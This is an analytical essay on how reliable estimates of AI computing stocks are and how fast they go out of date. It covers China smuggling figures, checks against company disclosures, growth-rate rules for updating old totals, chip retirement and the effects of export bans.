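Agreement between two estimates is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Much of the agreement about China doesn't pass this test. The smuggling estimates rely on some of the same evidence, and ChinaTalk takes its Nvidia, AMD and Huawei figures from Epoch. Epoch's smuggling report also thanks both CNAS authors and ChinaTalk's analyst for feedback.

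*What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), later written by one of those CNAS authors, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's compute. ChinaTalk's figures imply 52%. The similar results provide little confirmation because the earlier estimates are closely related.

ChinaTalk's second estimate is a better case. A different analyst, Nick Corvino, worked from demand, estimating the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. He and the first analyst compared results only after both had finished, and both got about 2.8 million H100e. This agreement makes a total of 500,000 or 10 million much less plausible.

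The close match between the two methods' results is probably partly luck, so it doesn't show that 2.8 million is accurate to a few percent. If both methods were as uncertain as ChinaTalk's published range, their results would typically differ by about a third and would come within 5% of each other only about one time in ten.

Figures can also match while measuring different things. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* puts the compute installed in the United States in 2027 at six or seven times the compute available to Chinese firms, before any tightening of controls. Epoch's customs-based shares, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, also give a ratio of about seven. But Rhodium Group includes chips that Chinese firms can use abroad, while Epoch counts only chips in China. On Rhodium's basis, the ratio would have been about five at the end of 2025, using ChinaTalk's figure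 of 2.8 million H100e for Chinese firms and roughly 14 million in the United States.

### Estimates checked against company figures

The best test of an estimate is a true count that becomes public afterwards. There are few of these, and they all concern American companies:

| Estimate | Estimated | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s and H200s through October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
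| Nvidia Blackwells through October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Amazon Trainiums | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% |
| First GB200 cluster at Colossus 2 | 110,000 | about 110,000 | about 0 |
| CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, implied by its chips | $4.93 billion | $5.1 billion | −3% |

Only the Trainium and Colossus estimates were published before the company concerned released its own figure. One was almost exactly right and the other was badly wrong. Epoch already had Nvidia's disclosure when it settled its prices, and it could have adjusted its assumptions about CoreWeave's rental rates if the revenue had not matched.

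Epoch's errors for Nvidia chips partly cancel. Its total for the two generations is 6.84 million chips, 2% below Nvidia's 7 million. Measured in H100 equivalents, the total is about 7% too low, because the chips Epoch undercounts are the faster ones. For Blackwells alone, a range of ±17%, like the one Epoch gives for B200s in early 2025, would have an upper limit of 2.97 million, just short of the figure Nvidia disclosed.

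Company figures also contain errors. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had earned $100 billion from its 4 million H100s and H200s, but Epoch's breakdown of Nvidia's accounts gives about $126 billion. At the price Huang's figures imply, $25,000 per chip, $126 billion would mean about 5 million chips. Huang's numbers were probably rounded, so an error of 8% is hard to distinguish from no error.

The Trainium case is the most instructive because Epoch's analysts had expressed confidence. In late January 2026, shortly before Amazon's disclosure, their table still described them as "relatively confident" that Amazon had shipped more than 2 million Trainium2s.

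#### What courts and regulators have revealed

Court cases have confirmed very little of the smuggling total. For one company on its list of alleged diversions, Hao Global, Epoch cites a plea deal for the 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, about 1% of the chips on the list. The much larger numbers in the Supermicro indictment are allegations.

Epoch estimates that anywhere from zero to all 50,000 of Megaspeed's unaccounted-for chips went to China, and the US government's action against the company didn't narrow that range. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted exports to Megaspeed in November because of a "significant risk" of diversion. The department didn't say in the rule that any diversion took place.

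#### Revisions

Where there is no true count, the size of an estimator's revisions gives some idea of the errors. Several have been large:

- Epoch cut its Trainium estimate by 44% after Amazon's disclosure.
- Epoch raised the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% after experts corrected its assumptions about the mix of models. It later gave an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e around an estimate of almost 4 million. Undoing the revision would take that estimate to about 2.9 million, below the lower limit.
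- ChinaTalk raised its median for compute smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, or 30%, after a single news story, the Supermicro indictment.

Figures for Huawei have moved even more. An earlier Epoch AI article cited a reported target of 400,000 Ascend 910s for 2025, and Epoch later estimated 800,000 for the year. This wasn't strictly a revision, because the first figure was a target, but an analyst who had used it would have had half the later estimate.

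#### What follows from so few tests

Too few published 90% intervals have been checked to tell whether they contain the true value 90% of the time. If they contained it only 70% of the time, the true value would still fall inside the interval in five out of five independent checks about one time in six. Distinguishing the two rates would take dozens of checks, and no checks exist for Huawei's output, total smuggling or any country's stock.

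The available checks probably also make the methods look more accurate than they are, because they come from companies that publish accounts, where the evidence was already good. The 90% intervals for China are probably somewhat too narrow, since even the estimates for better-documented American chips were often revised by 30% or more.

### The United States and small countries

The same error can be small relative to the US stock and large relative to another country's. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 14 million H100e. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of restricted chips in China. If all 1.6 million H100e at the top of Epoch's smuggling interval had come from American stock that analysts still counted there, the true US total would be 12.4 million, and the estimate would be 13% too high. Adding the same chips to China's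 1.2 million would more than double China's total.

Most of the uncertainty in the US total comes from the world total. The US share is more certain, because an error in Nvidia's prices changes the US and world totals in the same direction. Epoch's interval for Google's TPUs is 1.4 million H100e wide, which is only a tenth of the US total.

For a small country that re-exports chips, the error can be larger than the estimate. If a country imports 500,000 ± 75,000 H100e and re-exports 400,000 ± 100,000, the estimate of what remains is 100,000. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in that estimate is √(75,000² + 100,000²) = 125,000, so the range runs from below zero to 225,000. The records therefore can't establish whether the country has any AI chips, even though imports are known to within 15% and re-exports to within 25%.

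Malaysia may have had a problem like this. The gap Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian trade records could represent up to 134,000 H100e at normal prices. That is 7% of the central estimate of China's total, but almost four times the compute Malaysia's Nusajaya campus had at the end of 2024. Epoch could measure the campus's growth since then without trade records. For a country with a few large data centers, measuring the sites directly can therefore give a much narrower range than subtracting exports from imports.

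## How fast an estimate goes out of date

The stock of AI compute keeps growing, so even an estimate that was exactly right when published becomes too low. Within a year, this error is larger than most of the error bars on the original figure.

### Which growth rate to use

Epoch AI estimates that AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. Its October 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 is about 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months.

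Epoch presents the 3.3-fold rate as growth in total capacity, but it fitted both trends to quarterly sales. The rates differ mainly because one trend starts in 2024, while the other starts in 2022 and so includes the roughly sixfold growth in sales in 2023, when demand for Nvidia's H100 surged after ChatGPT's release.

A growth rate for sales also applies to the stock if it stays steady for long enough. If each quarter's sales are *r* times the previous quarter's, then:

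**stock = latest quarter's sales × r ÷ (r − 1)**

If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, *r* is about 1.26, and the stock is roughly five times the latest quarter's sales. The actual ratio at the end of 2025 was also about five, with 20 million H100e sold in total and about 4 million of them in the last quarter. The stock should therefore now grow at about the same rate as sales, so nine months is the better doubling time for projections.

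The stock grew faster than that until recently. The sales in Epoch's table add up to 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2023 and 6.9 million by the end of 2024. The stock then roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the 20 million date from that year. "More than half in 2025" would allow an end-2024 total of up to just under 10 million, which is too high.

Growth in 2026 could differ from 2.5-fold, and a range of twofold to threefold seems reasonable. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected the stock to roughly triple again. But it also reported that the largest cloud companies were raising capital spending by about 70% a year while chips became about 30% more cost-effective, which together imply growth of only about 2.2-fold (1.7 × 1.3). The October analysis found signs of a further slowdown, though these were not statistically significant and might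 reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Growth rates go out of date too. Epoch AI once estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. In 2024, the total for chips sold since 2022 rose from 1.4 million to 4.7 million H100e. Projecting from the end of 2023 at the old rate would have given 3.1 million, a third too low.

### The aging rule

If the stock doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in *t* months. A figure that is *t* months old is therefore this fraction of today's stock:

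**old figure ÷ today's stock = 2^(−t/T)**

| Age of figure | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 79% |
| 6 months | 55% | 63% |
| 12 months | 30% | 40% |
| 24 months | 9% | 16% |

In early December 2026, the end-2025 total of 20 million H100e is 11 months old. If the stock doubles every nine months, the current total would be about 47 million, and the end-2025 figure would be 43% of it. Doubling every seven months gives 59 million, and annual growth of twofold to threefold gives 38 to 55 million.

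The older an estimate is, the more uncertainty about the growth rate compounds when the estimate is projected forward. Assuming annual growth of 4.1 times instead of 2.7 times makes the projection 1.5 times as high for a one-year-old figure and 2.3 times as high for a two-year-old figure.

How fast a figure goes out of date also depends on its unit. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center doubles every seven months in compute but every ten months in power, so a year-old record is about 30% of the current one in H100e and 44% in megawatts. Figures for the capacity to run AI agents go out of date even faster. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a year-old figure is 22% of the current one.

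The rule works for large totals but poorly for single companies or sites, which grow in steps. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, whereas they would have risen 26% with a nine-month doubling time. Between two versions of Epoch AI's data-center list, the estimate for Colossus 2 rose by a third, from 1.11 million to 1.48 million H100e.

### Comparing the published totals

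Three world totals appeared in 2026, or could be worked out from published figures:

| Published | World total | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| January | More than 15 million H100e | Chips sold through about October 2025 |
| May | About 20 million | Chips sold by the end of 2025 |
| August | About 44 million (implied) | Chips supposedly deployed in July 2026 |

The January figure comes from Epoch's sales database, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the figure's publication to January 8. Measured between publication dates, the stock grew by a third in a little over four months, which implies doubling in almost 11 months. But the latest Nvidia and Broadcom accounts behind the January figure ended around the start of November 2025. Measured from then to the end of December, the same increase implies doubling in about five months.

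Neither result is reliable, because "more than 15 million" is a rounded minimum and Epoch revised its TPU and Trainium estimates between the two publications. The May article allows a better comparison, with cumulative sales of about 16 million H100e at the end of September 2025 and 20 million at the end of December. This growth implies a doubling time of just over nine months.

Liang's figures for listed data centers imply 44 million, which is more than the growth in chip sales would suggest. Starting from 20 million at the end of 2025, total sales would have reached 34 million by the end of July if they doubled every nine months, or 40 million if they doubled every seven. If chips take three months to install, deployed compute should have been only about 27 to 30 million. The gap supports the explanation that Liang's figures included unfinished sites.

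The late November version of Epoch AI's list, with 96 sites and 15.1 GW of IT power, fits better. At an assumed 1,100 H100e per megawatt, those sites would have about 17 million H100e. If that is 46% of deployed compute, the world total is about 36 million, close to the 37 million that the rule gives for chips sold by early September. This is a weak test, however, because Epoch AI calculates the 46% from its own sales data, and because the total could be anywhere from 21 to 55 million within the interval on that percentage.

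The list of data centers on Epoch AI's page grew from 75 sites in early August to 99 by early December, partly because researchers found data centers that already existed, so the list's growth doesn't measure data-center growth worldwide.

### Why shares age more slowly

A country's share changes only if its stock grows faster or slower than the world's:

**s(t) = s(0) × (national growth ÷ world growth)^t**

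Here *s* is the share, *t* is in years, and both growth rates are annual multiples.

For example, Nvidia's special models for China and Huawei's Ascends in Epoch's sales table add up to about 480,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or 7.0% of the world total. A year later the sum was 1.09 million. China's stock had grown 2.27-fold and the world's 2.9-fold, so China's share fell to about 5.5%, close to Epoch AI's ownership estimate of just over 5%. An analyst using year-old figures at the end of 2025 would have overstated China's share by less than a third, but understated its stock by more than half.

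The share of the world's stock held by the five largest American cloud companies also changed slowly. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 63% to 71% between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while the total stock grew about eightfold.

When only an old national total is available, it is often better to multiply the country's old share by a recent world total. If China had 8.5% of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, its total was 1.7 million. If its share hasn't changed, it would have about 4.0 million of the world's 47 million in early December 2026. If its stock has instead grown twofold a year while the world's has grown 2.5-fold, its share would be 6.9% and its total about 3.2 million. Both estimates are far above the 2025 total.

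### Delays between events and data

Each kind of evidence arrives late, but the delays don't all bias an estimate in the same direction:

| Source of delay | Typical length | Effect on an estimate of today's stock |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly accounts | Up to about four months | Leaves out the latest sales |
| Monthly customs releases | Usually a month or two | Leaves out the latest arrivals |
| Satellite images | Weeks to months between images | Too low for a growing site |
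| Court cases | Often a year or more | Too low for recent smuggling |
| Installation | About four months | Sales exceed the chips in operation |

Analysis adds further delay. Epoch's growth estimate of late October 2026 used Nvidia accounts up to July. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimated that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e the previous December, after quadrupling its compute in each of the two years before that. If that pace had continued, OpenAI would have been using about 4.5 million by the day of publication.

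Customs releases are among the quickest sources, but comparing two countries' records can take much longer. The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025 became public only in September 2026.

Charts can hide gaps between satellite images. Globaia's visualization of Epoch's data draws a straight line between two observations of a site, so a building that opened in one week can appear to have filled up over five months. For the present month, the visualization uses the last verified reading, which is too low if the site has grown since.

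Court cases are the slowest source of data. The Supermicro indictment became public in March 2026, about a year after some of the shipments it describes. Epoch AI's smuggling total stops at the end of 2025, so an analyst who adds it to 2026 figures for legal chips leaves out any chips smuggled in 2026.

### From sale to operation

Chips in operation are roughly the chips sold some months earlier. If installation takes *L* months, then:

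**operating stock = chips sold × 2^(−L/T)**

With a nine-month doubling time, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 correspond to 16 million in operation if the lag between sale and operation is three months, 15 million if it is four, and 13 million if it is six. Epoch's figures are about 16 million for a one-quarter lag and 12 million for two quarters.

The lag between a chip's sale and its operation probably varies a lot. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 it took only weeks. Cottier and Bye assumed a lag of four months for Huawei chips, which is a reasonable middle value for other chips too.

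Reporting and installation delays can cancel out. In late November, Nvidia accounts that end in July are four months old, but chips also take about four months to install, so total sales through July are a fair estimate of the chips running in November. An analyst who projects sales forward to November and treats the result as operating compute will overstate operating compute by about a third.

Installing chips more slowly than other countries also lowers a country's share of operating compute. If a country buys 10% of the world's chips but takes six months to install them, while everyone else takes three, its share is about 8%.

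### Retired and resold chips

Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last three to six years, but its sales totals don't subtract retirements. This makes little difference while sales grow quickly, because old chips are a small part of everything sold. If sales grow by a steady factor *g* each year, the fraction of all compute sold that is more than *n* years old is:

**older fraction = g^(−n)**

| Annual growth in sales | Older than 3 years | Older than 6 years |
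|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6% | 0.4% |
| 1.5-fold | 30% | 9% |
| 1.2-fold | 58% | 33% |

If chips lasted only three years and annual sales grew 2.5-fold each year, a world total that counts every chip ever sold would be only about 7% too high. If sales grew 1.2-fold each year instead, more than half of the chips in that total would no longer be in service. If sales held steady at 16 million H100e a year, the stock in service would eventually level off at 48 million H100e with three-year lifetimes and 96 million with six-year lifetimes.

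Retiring old chips affects chip counts more than it affects total compute. Nvidia sold about a million A100s and A800s in 2022 and 2023. They make up about 5% of the roughly 20 million AI chips that Epoch AI counts through 2025, but less than 2% of the compute.

How long chips last can also matter more for a country that has lost access to new ones. By Epoch's sales table, the A800s and H800s sold to China before the October 2023 ban add up to 155,000 H100e, or 14% of China's stock of legally imported and domestically made chips at the end of 2025. If they last three years, nearly all of them will be out of service by the end of 2026.

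Resale moves chips between countries without retiring them. If an American cloud company sold 100,000 old A100s abroad, it would move the equivalent of about 32,000 H100s, a negligible part of the US stock but possibly most of a small country's. An analyst who divided the customs value of the imported chips by the price of new ones would undercount the imports, because used chips are cheaper.

### When policy breaks the trend

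All these projections assume that the recent trend continues, but a government can end a national trend in a day. Epoch's estimates for Nvidia's H20, sold only in China, show the effect of the US ban in April 2025:

| Quarter | H20s sold |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 139,000 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 362,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 153,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 17,000 |

Sales had grown 2.6-fold in the year before the ban. At that rate, third-quarter sales would have been about 580,000 H20s, 34 times Epoch AI's estimate. Sales also fell more abruptly than the table shows, because most of the 153,000 probably represent April alone. Nvidia's fiscal quarter ran through April, and Epoch spreads each fiscal quarter's sales evenly over its months.

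The ban affected China's total compute less than its supply of H20s. H20s added at most 54,000 H100e a quarter, while Epoch's estimate of Huawei's quarterly output rose by 87,000 H100e between 2024 and 2025. An analyst who extrapolated only the H20 trend would have missed both the ban and the growth in domestic chips.

The rules for the faster H200 changed more than once within months. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing's import approvals. It moved capacity to Rubin chips for American customers, then announced in mid-March that it would restart H200 production. The roughly 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong could add about 600,000 H100e to the mainland's operating stock soon after Beijing approves them, or nothing if it keeps them out. Two scenarios would describe this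 better than a single growth rate.

### What an estimate needs to state

Readers can update an old estimate only if they know its reference date, unit, scope and growth assumption. For example, the world total of 20 million H100e is for December 2025, and readers who take it as a December 2026 figure will have a number that is too low by a factor of 2.3. If they read it as 20 million physical H100s, they will get the wrong number of chips and the wrong power demand. If they take chips sold to mean chips in operation, they will overstate the operating stock at the end of 2025 by a quarter to two thirds. Projecting the total to December 2026 gives 47 or 59 million H100e, depending on which of Epoch's two growth rates they use.

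A February 2026 note by Federal Reserve staff provides most of this information. Its cluster data were already seven months old, but the note gives their date, July 2025, and the numerical precision, and it labels the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

A complete statement of the world total could read: "Major chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e, measured by dense 8-bit speed, by December 31, 2025. The total includes retired chips and chips not yet installed. If it doubles every nine months, it reached about 47 million in early December 2026."
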